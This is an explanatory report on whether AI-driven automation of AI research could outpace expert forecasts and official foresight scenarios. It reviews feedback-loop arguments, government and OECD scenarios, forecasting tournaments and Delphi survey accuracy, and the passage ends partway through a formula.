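# Could AI-accelerated research outpace expert technology forecasts?

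## What it would mean for AI-driven research to outpace forecasts

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, defines AI research and development (R&D) as scientific and engineering work that improves what AI systems can do. The scientific work includes forming hypotheses, designing experiments and deciding which ideas deserve scarce computing power. Engineering tasks include writing code for experiments, finding bugs and building datasets.

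Nearly all AI research happens on computers, and AI systems do a growing share of it. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), they now write most of the code inside the companies that build them. The research produces better AI systems, which then speed up further research, in a research feedback loop. If this loop compounds, technology might change faster than forecasters expect. These forecasters include governments and international bodies, which publish scenarios and projections of long-run change (official foresight), and panels of experts, who put dates and probabilities on particular events.

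### Three loops

This kind of feedback predates AI. Better computer chips, for example, run better chip-design software, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that arguably most technologies have some such effect. Chan and colleagues think AI may differ in how much of the work it takes over. AI systems replace human researchers on more and more tasks, so each improvement speeds up a larger part of the next round of research.

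The software loop works through better algorithms, code and data. Suppose a company uses its best model for research, and the research produces a training method that needs half the computing power for the same result. The company can then train a more capable successor on the chips it already has. If the saving is in running models instead of training them, it can run twice as many copies. Either way, better or more numerous automated researchers start on the next round. The usual measure of progress is algorithmic efficiency, or how little computing power it takes to reach a given level of capability. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training time for a model at the level of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

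In the hardware loop, AI systems help design better chips and might one day help run the factories that make them. More and better chips are then used to build better AI. In the economic loop, a better AI system brings in more revenue, which buys more computing power and data. Cunningham and colleagues note that the economic loop is clearly already operating within individual companies, regardless of AI's effect on whole economies.

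The software feedback loop can run fastest because it requires no physical construction. A company can use an improved model for research almost as soon as it exists, whereas Chan and colleagues expect hardware improvements to take years of manufacturing and construction. Investment can grow faster than new facilities can be built, but the chips it buys still have to be manufactured. The software loop could also be unusually large. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems matched expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading company's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ.

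Even fast AI-driven research would take time, because a large training run can last three months or more and experiments also need chips. Companies can avoid some of the wait by improving a finished model instead of training a new one, but nobody knows how much progress that will allow.

### Good's argument and the missing step

The idea predates the technology. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good reasoned, the machine could design a better machine, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, later quoted the passage in *The Coming Technological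 Singularity*, an essay that helped make the idea famous.

A machine that can design a better machine will not necessarily produce each new design sooner than the last. Suppose a machine needs a year to design a successor that works 10% faster. If the next improvement of the same size takes 5% more work, the successor will finish it in about eleven and a half months, and progress speeds up. If it takes 20% more work, the successor will need about thirteen months, and progress slows down. Even with research fully automated, the pace depends on whether the work required for each improvement grows faster than the machines' speed.

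Cunningham and colleagues cite Good for this gap. Ideas can become harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones, and an input that AI cannot supply, such as chips for experiments, can hold up the rest of the research. In self-sustaining acceleration, AI progress keeps speeding up while human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stay fixed. This requires research to get easier faster than it gets harder, a condition that economists can state exactly.

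Participants in Toner's July 2025 workshop disagreed along similar lines. In one scenario, the "explosion", AI systems take over more and more of the research and multiply its productivity tenfold, then a hundredfold, then a thousandfold. In another, the "fizzle", they also take over more and more of the research, but each round of research yields too little to drive the next, and capabilities level off early. The two scenarios can look much the same at the start. Toner and colleagues concluded that it may be hard either to detect an explosion or to rule one out in advance.

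"Intelligence explosion" has more than one meaning. Cunningham and colleagues use it for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, while Chan and colleagues use it for an AI-driven speed-up that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. The looser definition is the useful one for judging forecasts, since physical limits rule out infinite capabilities.

Good's own forecasts were much too early. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), an earlier version of the argument, Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he bet against it. Three years later, he still thought an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not before the end of the century. His errors show that forecasts can also overestimate the pace of progress.

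### Three ways to outpace a forecast

People who say that events "outpaced" a forecast may mean quite different things, and some are much more embarrassing for the forecaster than others.

Suppose a forecaster gives even odds that AI systems will be able to carry out a months-long research project unaided by 2033, which makes 2033 the median forecast date. The forecaster also gives an 80% chance that this will happen between 2029 and 2045, a 10% chance that it will happen earlier, and a 10% chance that it will happen later. If it happens in 2031, it has outpaced the forecast in the weakest sense, by coming before the median date. But even a forecaster with excellent judgement should expect about half of all events to come before their median dates. One early arrival is therefore almost no evidence that forecasters tend to predict dates that are too late, but a long run of them on unrelated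 questions is considerable evidence.

If the event comes in 2028 instead, it falls before the stated range. Even a forecaster whose ranges are sound should miss in this way about one time in ten, so a single case can be dismissed. Several misses in the same direction suggest that the ranges are too narrow or in the wrong place.

The most serious case is a rate of change that exceeds every scenario anyone considered. Suppose a government planning office draws up slow, middling and fast scenarios, and events then move twice as fast as in the fast one. The office will have given that outcome no probability, and any plan it tested only against its scenarios will be untested against what happened. This matters most for official foresight, which often offers scenarios without odds. Events can outpace such a document by moving faster than all its scenarios, even though it has no median date to beat.

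### Why a steady trend can mislead

A feedback loop could make forecasts fail in this last way especially, and simple arithmetic shows why. Two measures of AI progress are useful here. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single score for each AI model. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

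Epoch AI found that after September 2024 the best ECI score rose in a straight line by 14 points a year. A forecaster who rounds that to 15 and extends the line would expect a gain of 45 points in three years. That is a bit more than twice the 20-point gap between Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025).

The rate of progress can also depend on the level already reached, as it does when better AI speeds up AI research. Suppose each year's gain is 15 points plus all the points gained since the start. The gains are then 15 points in the first year, 30 in the second and 60 in the third, for a total of 105. At a constant 15 points a year, the same progress would take seven years. Even a planner's "fast" scenario of 25 points a year would reach only 75 points after three years.

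The numbers are invented, but curves like these do produce most of their error late. After one year the two paths are identical, so a forecaster with a year of data cannot choose between them. After two years they are 15 points apart. Most of the gap opens in the third year, when the least time is left to respond.

Even forecasters who expect exponential growth can underestimate progress if the doubling time shortens. The time horizon has grown exponentially from the beginning, but Chan and colleagues give a doubling time of roughly seven months at first and about three months since 2024. Over three years, the horizon would multiply by about 35 at the earlier rate and by about 4,000 at the more recent one.

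A faster rate is not in itself evidence of a loop, however. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, and checked how well each predicted later results. Progress had sped up on three of the measures, including the ECI and the time horizon. The best fit for those three was a pair of straight lines, one for older models and another, two to three times steeper, for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. That looks more like a single speed-up caused by new methods than a rate that keeps climbing, but it is not conclusive, because several accelerating curves also fitted well.

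The same ambiguity affects newer evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's AI capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, then noted that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans across all domains, within a year. A forecaster who assumes the doubled rate stays constant gets a later date from the same measurement, so the forecast depends almost entirely on whether the acceleration compounds.

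### Capability, technology and society

Forecasts also differ in whether they predict AI capability, technology, or effects on society. An AI system that gets better at proposing drug molecules is an advance in AI capability. A drug that works in patients is an advance in technology. Millions of people taking the drug and living longer is an effect on society. Each step depends on a good deal besides the one before it, but writers on AI often assume that faster progress in AI capability will automatically speed up the other two.

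Even within AI, some capabilities could accelerate without others. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities that help to improve algorithms from broad ones that are useful across the economy. They show that a feedback loop could accelerate the narrow capabilities while the broad ones keep improving at their old pace. Past data contain some sign of this unevenness. The three measures that Epoch AI found to be accelerating rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and companies can therefore train models by trial and error at enormous scale.

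Experts disagree more sharply about how much AI capability would speed up technology. Some participants at the 2025 workshop found it self-evident that AI good enough to do AI research would be good at most other things. Others expected it to need costly new data for each new field. Toner and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to how well AI systems can learn a new task from little data, and how often even the best experts in a field have to proceed by trial and error, with each experiment shaping the next. If trial and error is usually necessary, a million automated researchers may spend much of their time waiting for results. Chan and colleagues, who take the possibility of an intelligence explosion very seriously, accept that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology by much, because running experiments, obtaining specialised materials and complying with regulation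 all take time. In a note printed with Good's 1962 essay, an editor similarly wrote that some scientific problems might hold up even a very good artificial intelligence for a very long time.

Effects on society come later still, and they may not all lag by the same amount. In an example from Chan and colleagues, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines. But a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one person at a time. Faster design could therefore bring the danger forward by more than the defence.

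A finance ministry's projection of employment in 2040 might therefore still hold after a year in which every forecast of AI capability proved wrong, though it might not if firms adopted the new systems unusually fast. The ECI and the time horizon measure what AI systems can do on tests and tasks, so they can't show what employers and workers will do, which is what the ministry is trying to predict.

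## Official foresight reports: what they project and how they are made

Official foresight on AI consists mainly of scenarios, while governments' economic projections assume a rate of productivity growth that a research feedback loop could change. The newest official reports on AI include automated research, but broader reports and budget projections usually leave it out, largely because of their methods.

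### How the methods work

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. A facilitator sends the same questions to a panel of experts, who answer anonymously. The facilitator then shares a summary of the answers and the reasons for them, and the experts may revise their answers. The answers usually stop changing much after two or three rounds.

Facilitators could account for a feedback loop in the questions they ask. If a facilitator asks battery experts when a new kind of battery will power most cars, the experts will probably assume that battery research continues at roughly its usual speed. The facilitator could ask for a second date, on the assumption that AI does half of the research by 2030, but that makes the questionnaire longer and asks the experts to judge something outside their field. A panellist can still raise AI unprompted. But if nine people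 answer 2040 and one answers 2030, the tenth will see in the next summary how far their answer is from the others, and people in that position tend to move towards the group.

Horizon scanners look for early signs of change in papers, patents and company announcements. They write a note on anything that looks new, then group the notes and rank them by likely importance. Grouping can hide a feedback loop, because a loop is a relationship between items. A better coding assistant might go under "software" and a cheaper way to train models under "AI", even if the assistant helped to produce the training method. Much of the evidence is also held inside AI companies, so scanners who rely on public sources will find it late or not at all.

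Scenario planners start by identifying what is uncertain. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) explains how the UK government's science advisers built their first set of AI scenarios in 2023. With more than 70 experts, they picked five factors that were both important and highly uncertain: AI's capability, access to it, its safety, its adoption, and geopolitics. They wrote two extreme but plausible outcomes for each, which gave 32 possible combinations. They discarded the inconsistent ones, leaving 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The 2026 update treats job losses as a sixth uncertainty.

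Experts can include automated research as one of the uncertainties in this process if they take it seriously enough. It also affects which combinations of outcomes are consistent. Very capable AI that few firms use seems odd if capability grows slowly, because firms have time to catch up, but natural if capability grows quickly.

Budget projections work differently. Economists commonly split the growth of an economy into three parts:

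output growth = productivity growth + (capital's share of income × growth in capital) + (labour's share of income × growth in hours worked)

Productivity here means total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra machines and work do not explain. It captures most of the effect of better technology. The US Congressional Budget Office, for example, estimates the economy's potential in roughly this way. Forecasters can project the workforce from births, retirements and migration, but they have no comparable guide to future inventions, so they rely heavily on past productivity growth.

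A feedback loop would make productivity growth depend on how good AI had become, and a long average would hide the change for years. Suppose productivity grows by 1% a year for 17 years and then by 2%, 3% and 4%. The 20-year average is 1.3%, so a forecaster who relies on it will project 1.3% growth right after a year of 4%. Forecasters can adjust the figure by judgement, but they have good reason to do so slowly, because a finance ministry that plans for a boom that never comes will borrow more than it intended.

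### What the documents project

The National Intelligence Council, which does long-range analysis for the US intelligence agencies, published *Global Trends 2040* in 2021. The report is the oldest covered here. It projects that technological change will speed up over the following two decades, with the time needed to develop, deploy and retire a technology shrinking from decades to years. Its chart of AI's progress runs from aircraft autopilots and spam filters to self-driving cars, but marks the arrival of general AI, which could match people across all kinds of tasks, as "unclear".

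The technology chapter does describe a feedback loop between materials and manufacturing, a "virtuous cycle" in which advances in one drive advances in the other. The council expected AI to help speed up this cycle but did not apply the idea to AI research itself. That omission is understandable in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out.

The council has not corrected the omission, because the United States no longer produces the report. The council's Strategic Futures Group used to write one every four years. In August 2025 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the council, announced it was abolishing the group. ODNI's *Fact Sheet* accused the group of pushing a partisan agenda and faulted the analytic standards of its draft for 2025. Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent* relays former officials'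 view that the group was instead abolished because the report's warnings about climate change got in the way of the administration's support for fossil fuels.

The British scenarios are far more specific about AI. The Government Office for Science's 2026 set describes five scenarios for 2030 that follow three trajectories of AI progress, and AI contributes to AI research in all of them. If progress slows, AI speeds up the research without fully automating it. If progress continues at its current pace, AI automates a large part of the work, but returns diminish as computing power and good data run short. In the fastest scenario, "Take-Off", automated research leads to rapid rounds of self-improvement. From 2029, the leading systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and make decades' worth of scientific breakthroughs in years.

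The scenarios therefore differ mainly in what holds automated research back. The Government Office for Science thinks full automation will probably require AI to produce original ideas and to handle work that nobody can check automatically, such as choosing hypotheses. If AI can't do these things, human decisions could limit the speed of research in laboratories where machines do almost everything else. Even in the Take-Off scenario, clinical trials remain a bottleneck and economic growth reaches only the levels of the post-war boom.

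The planners have also changed the slow scenarios since 2023. They replaced "AI Disappoints" with "Slow Burn" because they now think AI is unlikely to disappoint conclusively. Even the lowest capability score in the new set represents systems substantially better than those of mid-2026. The first set did not appear until April 2025, so some readers were reading ideas about AI that were well over a year old.

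A working paper from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, covers a similar range, though it does not represent the organisation's official views. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four scenarios in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Each has a historical parallel. Passenger aircraft stopped getting faster after about 1960, the discovery of new antibiotics slowed once researchers had found the easy ones, computer chips kept doubling in power for five decades, and the cost of DNA sequencing fell faster than exponentially.

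In the accelerating scenario, AI's help with AI research is one of several causes, alongside larger training runs and new breakthroughs. Hobbs and colleagues also gave reasons to doubt this scenario, such as shortages of energy or computing power and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Most of the experts they interviewed expected something between slower and continued progress, though some thought human-level or even superhuman AI plausible by 2030. Hobbs and colleagues gave no odds for the four scenarios and concluded that the evidence could not rule any of them out.

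The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), had guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. Its summary treats the disagreement over research automation as unresolved. Progress to 2030 could slow or plateau because of shortages of data or energy, continue at its current rate, or "accelerate dramatically", for instance if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. AI systems already seem to be doing so. The British planners note that AI companies use AI to accelerate key parts of their research, and METR's later assessment of Anthropic supports this.

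The agreement between these documents is weaker evidence than it looks because they share sources and experts. Bengio and colleagues drew on the OECD's research for their scenarios, and seven of the nine experts the OECD interviewed also chaired or advised the international report. The OECD and the British planners both rely on METR's time horizon. If this shared evidence is misleading, all three documents could easily be wrong in the same direction.

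| Body and date | Looks ahead to | Method | Speed of AI | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Council, 2021 | 2040 | Analysis of trends, plus five world scenarios | Technology in general speeds up; arrival of general AI "unclear" | Absent from the technology chapter |
| Government Office for Science, June 2026 | 2030, with an outlook to 2040 | Scenarios built from six uncertainties | Slows, continues or takes off | Partial in four scenarios; drives the fifth |
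| Hobbs and colleagues (OECD), February 2026 | 2030 | Scenarios, interviews, horizon scanning and trend extrapolation | Stalls, slows, continues or accelerates | One of several causes of acceleration |
| Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | 2030 | Expert review of research | Slows or plateaus, continues or accelerates | A possible cause of dramatic acceleration |

Outside government, *The future of AI* by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, presents scenarios ranging from a new slump in AI to an intelligence explosion.

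### Which scenarios events have overtaken

The OECD scenarios are the easiest to check because they include numbers. Hobbs and colleagues produced these by trend extrapolation, which means fitting a curve to past data and extending it. A feedback loop would change the curve's rate, but the size of a change that has not happened yet cannot be estimated from past data, so they had to choose it. For software, they started from a time horizon of 137 minutes, METR's figure for GPT-5 in August 2025, and a doubling time of seven months, then applied a different rule in each scenario.

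The Government Office for Science reports that METR's figure had reached 12 hours by February 2026, the month the paper came out. The last two columns of the table extend that figure, one using the older doubling time of seven months and the other using the more recent one of about three months.

| OECD scenario | Rule for the time horizon | Software tasks in mid-2030 | Date reached at the older rate | Date reached at the recent rate |
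|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | Stops at twice the 2025 level | 4 hours | Passed by February 2026 | Passed by February 2026 |
| Progress Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 48 hours | April 2027 | August 2026 |
| Progress Continues | Doubles every seven months | 576 hours | May 2029 | July 2027 |
| Progress Accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | Over 730 hours | After July 2029 | After August 2027 |

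The paper's figures for longer tasks can mislead because they are in 24-hour days rather than working days (it counts a month as 43,830 minutes). The 24-day task in "Progress Continues" would take someone working eight hours a day about 72 working days, or more than three months. The accompanying description mentions tasks that take a person "roughly a month", so a policymaker who reads only the description will picture a weaker system than the one in the calculation.

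On this measure, progress had already passed the stalling scenario by the time that scenario was published. It had also passed the fastest scenario, "Progress Accelerates", at least for the moment, which is the most serious kind of miss. In that scenario the first doubling still takes seven months, so the horizon would be about four and a half hours in March 2026 and would not reach 12 hours until around the end of the year.

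The lead is still early and is on only one measure, the time horizon, which covers well-defined tasks, mostly in programming. The OECD extrapolated progress on six other kinds of task, and for one of them, driving without human help, the doubling time was 20 months. AI progress could also stop next year at a much higher level than the OECD assumed, in which case the general idea of a stall would be right even though the OECD's numbers were wrong.

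The chosen rate of acceleration matters enormously. If the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less time, the total for any number of doublings can never exceed

7 + 6.3 + 5.67 + … = 7 ÷ 0.1 = 70 months.

The curve would therefore reach infinity in under six years. Hobbs and colleagues stop it at one month because they think the measure is no longer useful beyond that point. They call the 10% figure relatively arbitrary, and changing it can move the arrival of the capabilities in their accelerating scenario by a decade. Those capabilities would arrive in 2027 if each doubling came 30% faster than the last, in 2034 if it came 3% faster, and in 2037 with no acceleration.

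A related problem in the British document is that its introduction and its annex of evidence give different growth rates. The introduction says the time horizon grew from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, a 180-fold increase in 23 months, or a doubling about every three months. The annex still gives a doubling time of about seven months. At that rate, the time horizon would have reached only about 40 minutes by February 2026.

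In the scenarios where progress simply continues, by 2030 AI completes tasks that take a person a month or longer. The time horizon would reach a working month, about 160 hours, around the start of 2027 at the recent rate and in the spring of 2028 at the older one, so for programming these scenarios are slower than either trend. In the planners' slow trajectory, by 2030 AI completes programming tasks that take a person days, but the current time horizon of 12 hours is already a day and a half of work. The Government Office for Science warns, however, that the time horizon does not directly measure messier kinds of work, where these scenarios could still prove too fast.

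### What scenarios are for

People who write scenarios would object to grading them like this. ODNI's National Intelligence Council said Global Trends was meant to prepare readers for "an array of possible futures", rather than predict a specific one. The Government Office for Science similarly argues that nobody can calculate sensible odds when even the range of possible outcomes is unknown. A minister who hears that steady progress is 70% likely might plan for nothing else. Officials given five scenarios have to ask how a policy would fare in each, and even a scenario that never comes true can expose a weakness in the policy.

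The UK's Department of Health and Social Care has used the scenarios in this way. Its officials judged that they could safely assume advanced AI, and that the real uncertainty was how the health system would use it. They set aside the two slow scenarios, so it would make little difference to them if AI advanced faster than those scenarios describe. They moved the other three further into the future and tested the results with clinicians, regulators and academics.

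This defence works less well where preparation takes a long time. Suppose a department needs three years to hire and train inspectors for automated laboratories. If it starts in 2026, it will be ready for a take-off in 2029 but not for one in 2027, even if the scenario was otherwise right. The British guidance tells officials to ask what they would need to measure to know which future they were heading for, but it does not give an answer.

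Leaving out probabilities also has a drawback. A set of scenarios that runs from a plateau to superintelligence is almost impossible to prove wrong, but it does little to help a treasury decide how much to spend preparing for each one. Officials still weight the scenarios when they divide up a budget, even if they don't record the weights.

Scenarios meant only to widen planning can still fail by leaving out a future that planners need to consider. The Government Office for Science lists one such gap among the limitations of its scenarios. AI could become very capable while law, cost or habit keeps most organisations from using it much, but the office rates adoption at 4 or 5 out of 5 in all three of its scenarios with advanced AI. A fast research loop would make this combination of high capability and low adoption more likely, because AI would improve faster than hospitals, courts and firms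 could change how they work.

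## How expert technology forecasts have fared against events

Many forecasters have put dates and probabilities on technological events, although most official scenarios don't include them, and enough of those dates have passed to check the forecasts. Forecasters underestimated AI's progress on tests, sometimes badly, but expected too much progress in several other fields.

### The 2022 tournament

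From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants included experts on particular threats, such as AI or climate change, and superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate forecasts. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 38 questions, out of 172, that had resolved by mid-2025.

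Four of these concerned AI's performance on tests. Three used benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exams in dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a level it reached in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's shorter account of the results, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

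| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Giving a probability of 43.5% to something that then happens is hardly a mistake, but four forecasts that were all too low are harder to excuse. If the questions were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 30,000 that all four would turn out this way, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. But better language models raise all these scores together, so for both groups the result is closer to one big surprise than to four. If the four outcomes always occurred together, the chance could be as high as 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The superforecasters were therefore probably too cautious about AI in 2022,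 while the evidence that the experts were too cautious is weaker.

By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. The AI experts may have understood their field better, but the same pattern would appear if specialists were optimistic about whatever they work on.

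Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than a sample of the educated public. Individual forecasters still failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which favours such rules. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but even the median did not clearly beat the trend rule.

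### Other forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters had made similar errors earlier, in a series of contests to predict AI benchmark scores that Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, began in 2021. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports that scores on tests such as MATH were far higher than both AI experts and superforecasters had thought likely. The crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus and Steinhardt's own predictions were the best calibrated, meaning their stated odds best matched what happened. Superforecasters recruited through the company Hypermind missed by the most.

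Forecasters had seen those results by the time of the follow-up contest, but they underestimated progress again, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). Machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved, while superforecasters' forecasts were still too low. Generalists who assume the world will change as slowly as it usually does may need more than one surprise to drop that assumption in a field where it fails.

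A later group of forecasters did much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored 421 people's forecasts of the state of AI at the end of 2025.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research problems (1 = human baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
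| Cybench: cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on two of the five benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. The FrontierMath forecast was easier than it looks, because OpenAI's o3 model had raised the score to 24% before the survey closed. The sample was also unusual, since the organisers recruited mainly through a newsletter and social media, and half the respondents expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. The survey therefore shows that people who expect fast progress can forecast benchmarks a year ahead, but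 it is weak evidence about experts in general.

The same forecasters underestimated revenue by almost half. Some of the gap arose because they were shown an outdated starting figure, but even tripling the correct figure of about $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion. They also gave just a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risk to "high", which it did. They expected far more public concern about technology than there was.

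Even for benchmarks, whether forecasts are too high or too low depends on the question. elifland's Metaculus question *What will be the best non-human SAT-style score* (2022) covered the hard questions in QuALITY, a benchmark on which the tournament's participants had been too pessimistic. The community forecast was 80.6 and the result was 69.7, though only 36 people took part.

So far, success on questions like these hasn't identified whose longer-run forecasts to trust. In the 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about existential risk. In the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later.

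### How survey medians have moved

Researchers can't yet score forecasts of human-level AI, but they can compare successive surveys. Three large surveys asked AI researchers when there would be a 50% chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They also asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first survey, which had 352 respondents, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the most recent, which had 2,778.

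| Year of survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The median forecast for tasks moved by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then by 13 years between 2022 and 2023, after ChatGPT came out. Differences in who answered could explain some of the change, but a shift that large suggests that most respondents had not expected anything like ChatGPT so soon.

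These medians do not reflect very firm beliefs, however, and a line fitted through them to predict the next one would mostly fit noise. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, yet the 2023 respondents put the two milestones almost 70 years apart. The wording of the question therefore affects the answers far more than a year of dramatic progress does. The occupation date also moved later between 2016 and 2022 before it moved earlier. An older survey from 2012 and 2013, which *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) describes, gave even odds of "high-level machine intelligence" by about 2040 to 2050. That is as early as the 2023 median, but the older definition was easier to meet because machines only had to do most human professions as well as a typical person.

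The 2016 survey also covered nearer milestones, and some of those came early. Respondents expected AI to write a good high-school essay by 2026, but language models could do so by 2023.

### Expert panels over decades

The longest record comes from Japan, whose government has run a large Delphi survey of experts about every five years since the early 1970s. Each survey covers developments up to 30 years ahead. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) reports how the forecasts in the first five surveys had fared about 20 years after each survey. Of the topics in the first, 28% had fully come about and another 36% had partly come about. For the fifth, from 1991, the figures were 10% and 58%.

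The survey's organisers usually quote a higher figure. In a 2010 review, *過去の予測調査に挙げられた科学技術は実現したのか* ("Did the technologies in past surveys come about?"), they reported that about 70% of the technologies had been realised "in some form", and took this as a sign that the method was fairly reliable. The institute's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023) found a similar share, about 70%, among 1,596 topics, mainly from the surveys of the 1990s. Both counts include partial successes and developments that came later than the experts expected, so they are much stronger evidence that panels can name plausible technologies than that panels can predict when they will arrive.

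Niyazov, Maibakh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Delphi survey accuracy in transportation*, applied a harder test to 167 transport topics from the 1992, 1997 and 2001 surveys. *HSE Experts Reveal Low Accuracy of Technology Forecasts in Transportation*, published by the researchers' own university, reports 647 observations and an accuracy of 26.4% in the first round and 23.4% in the second, meaning that about three in four forecasts had not come true. Transport is an especially hard case, since the Japanese organisers had already found low rates in transport and energy, and much higher rates in health, the life sciences and the environment.

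The second round of the Delphi survey did not improve the forecasts, although that is its purpose. If the observations divide about evenly between the rounds, a drop of three points could easily be chance, so the result is better evidence that repetition failed to help than that it did harm. HSE University also reports that the second round sometimes spread the experts' estimates further apart. Yokoo and Koshiba, in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, found more agreement after repetition in a later Japanese survey, though experts can agree more closely on a date that is still wrong. The range of answers narrowed for about half the topics, and the median date changed for about a fifth, usually to two or three years later.

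In the transport study, forecasts were least accurate for technologies in the middle of their development, when companies were first putting them to use. Forecasts for early research and for the spread of established products were more accurate. One of the researchers suggests that many technologies work at that middle stage but fail commercially, and that experts struggle to tell which of several similar designs will win, as with battery and hydrogen cars.

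Delphi results, however, make forecasters look too optimistic even if they overlook just as much as they exaggerate. A panel judges only the developments on its list, so an important technology that nobody listed never counts as a miss. Published lists of predictions have the same bias. State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026), a self-graded record of the report's yearly forecasts, counts 31 hits, 8 partial hits and 20 misses from 2018 to 2024. Almost all the misses are things that failed to happen in time.

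Smaller studies also find that long-range judgement is poor. *Should we trust the oracle?* (1977) went back to the contributors to a 1969 Delphi forecast that had proved over-optimistic and found many disillusioned with the exercise. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* was similarly critical of the breakthrough technologies picked by MIT's *Technology Review*. It recommends tracking how fast components such as chips are improving instead of looking for scientific breakthroughs. Fye and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested nine features of forecasts and found that only two affected accuracy. Forecasts were more accurate if they used quantitative rather than qualitative methods or had short horizons.

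### Forecasting from past trends

The simplest quantitative method is to assume that a technology's cost will keep falling at its past rate. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat cost as a random walk with drift:

log cost next year = log cost this year + drift + noise

The drift is the average yearly change, and the noise is a random shock. Because each year starts from where the last one ended, shocks accumulate instead of cancelling out. A forecaster estimates the drift from the last *m* yearly changes and extends it *h* years ahead. If the shocks are independent, the average squared error, measured in units of one year's squared noise, is

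(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (h + h²/m)

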